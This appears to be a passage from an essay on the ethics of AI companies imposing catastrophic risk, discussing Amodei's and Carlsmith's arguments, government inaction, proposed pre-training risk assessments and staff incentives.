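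But if a year's work would reduce a risk, a benefit that will still be available next year isn't a reason to take that risk today. Suppose, very generously, that powerful AI would prevent every death from the day it arrived. About 60 million people die each year, so a year's delay would mean 60 million deaths that AI could have prevented, or roughly 0.75 per cent of the people now alive. If the delay cut the chance of killing everyone by more than 0.75 percentage points, it would on average prevent more deaths among people now alive than it allowed. Amodei believes that an extra year or two could "greatly reduce" the risk of something going seriously wrong. The benefits he describes are therefore a reason to build AI eventually, and they are consistent with his call to slow down.

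Carlsmith accepts that the medical and economic benefits are serious, but he doesn't think they currently justify anyone developing superintelligence. He thinks this is probably true even for an entirely selfish person, since a few years of delay would improve their own chance of survival. This may not hold for everyone. A man with six months to live could reasonably want AI companies to hurry, while his healthy granddaughter could reasonably want them to wait. Adding up the lives at stake doesn't explain why either of them should have to accept the other's choice.

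The size of a benefit also doesn't show that someone may impose the risk that comes with it. A surgeon who is sure that an operation would help still has to ask the patient, unless the patient is unconscious and can't wait. People at risk from AI can be asked, and they disagree. If great benefits were enough, anyone able to produce them, including the hobbyist, would be permitted to impose the risk. Amodei says that society must have a say in how people use the technology. That makes it difficult to treat its benefits as permission to endanger people before they have had their say.

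### Governments that haven't stopped them

Leaders who ask for regulation are more likely to say that they can't wait for governments to act than that they may go ahead because nobody has stopped them, which they seldom say outright. In *Policy on the AI Exponential*, Amodei compares political institutions to Treebeard, Tolkien's wise tree who needs a whole day to say hello. In September he added that companies should set standards together while legislators catch up.

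According to Mynavi News' *Anthropic、次期AIモデルの事前学習を6週間以上延期 CEOが規制の5原則を提唱* (2026), Amodei called in November for laws requiring developers to assess the risks of a new frontier model before training it and again before releasing it. Under his proposal, authorities could block either step if the model's safeguards were too weak for its abilities. Such laws would close much of the gap between a risk that public officials have authorised and one they merely haven't forbidden.

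David Sacks, a frequent critic of Amodei, replied to the September essay that the companies could easily avoid building superintelligence by agreeing not to build it. He thought that demanding a favoured set of regulations first looked like blackmail. That seems unfair to someone asking for limits on his own company, but Sacks is right that companies don't need a law to stop. The usual answer is again the argument about rivals, that if one company stops, the others won't. Without that argument, the government's slowness doesn't explain why a company should continue.

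A company that has asked for limits can still say that it tried. If the owner of a paint factory asks the legislature to ban dumping and it refuses, nobody can accuse him of lobbying to keep a gap in the law and then using it as an excuse. But his request doesn't clean the river, and the family downstream will want to know how much solvent he dumped while he waited.

Officials have also begun to answer. Alberto reports that President Trump rejected a slowdown, saying that "whoever wins AI wins". His statement is closer to a decision than silence would be. AI Futures Project's *How to pace the US frontier* argues that the American government could already require companies to pace development with almost no preparation. If so, an executive might say that the government knowingly chose to let him continue. But Trump was mainly talking about who would win, and he didn't say he had examined a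 particular company's tests and found the danger to the public acceptable.

Amodei gives a good reason not to rely too heavily on official permission. Mowshowitz quotes his view that AI companies should pay for harm they cause by failing to take reasonable care, even if they have complied with every AI regulation. If following a law doesn't settle what a company owes the people it harms, the absence of a law can't settle it either. The government also hasn't stopped the hobbyist, so its inaction doesn't set the companies apart from him.

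### People who grant the objection and join anyway

Carlsmith joined Anthropic even though he thinks that "no private company should be in a position to impose this kind of risk" on everyone alive. He thinks the only viable justification for trying to develop superintelligence is that someone else might develop it otherwise, and that a wiser and better coordinated world wouldn't allow any of the current AI companies, including Anthropic, to try.

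Carlsmith thinks Anthropic probably does more good than harm, because it can study dangerous models, share what it learns and support regulation, though he is less sure of this than he would like to be. But he doesn't think his decision to work there depends on it, because someone can improve a harmful institution from inside, and he believes that some safety researchers do this without wronging anyone. One reader called his essay a full justification for not working at Anthropic that somehow reached the opposite conclusion, but his position is more coherent than that. Another reader answered that Carlsmith weighed the objections differently.

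A doctor could similarly join an invading army to treat wounded civilians. The civilians would want her there, and she might be permitted to go even though the army shouldn't have invaded. Her permission wouldn't extend to the general, who couldn't use her presence as evidence that the invasion was just. Carlsmith worries about giving a similar impression, and says he wrote partly to show how limited his endorsement was.

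The comparison is less favorable to employees whose work makes the models more capable. They can't say that the people at risk would want them there, unless the company's strategy succeeds. Many could say that someone else would take their job. Strümke, Slavkovik and Madai (2021), in *The social dilemma in artificial intelligence development*, think that a binding professional code like medicine's would help, because a developer who refused to do something unethical couldn't easily be replaced by a colleague bound by the same code. Their proposal concerns AI ethics generally, but such a code would give these employees a way to make it less true that someone else would do their job, provided it covered most of the people able to do it.

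Carlsmith also planned to accept Anthropic shares. A reader asked why someone whose work might convince him that further training was unsafe would say so if it meant losing a large sum. Carlsmith gave a partial answer: he intends to manage his finances so that he can afford to leave and to see the shares fall, but he admits that the incentive might still distort his judgment. He thinks a time may come when Anthropic should drop out of the race on its own, and wishes he were more confident that it would. Amodei has promised that Anthropic would stop if it stopped believing it could build AI safely. But he and his colleagues would have to recognise that this had happened, and the company's value depends on their not doing so.
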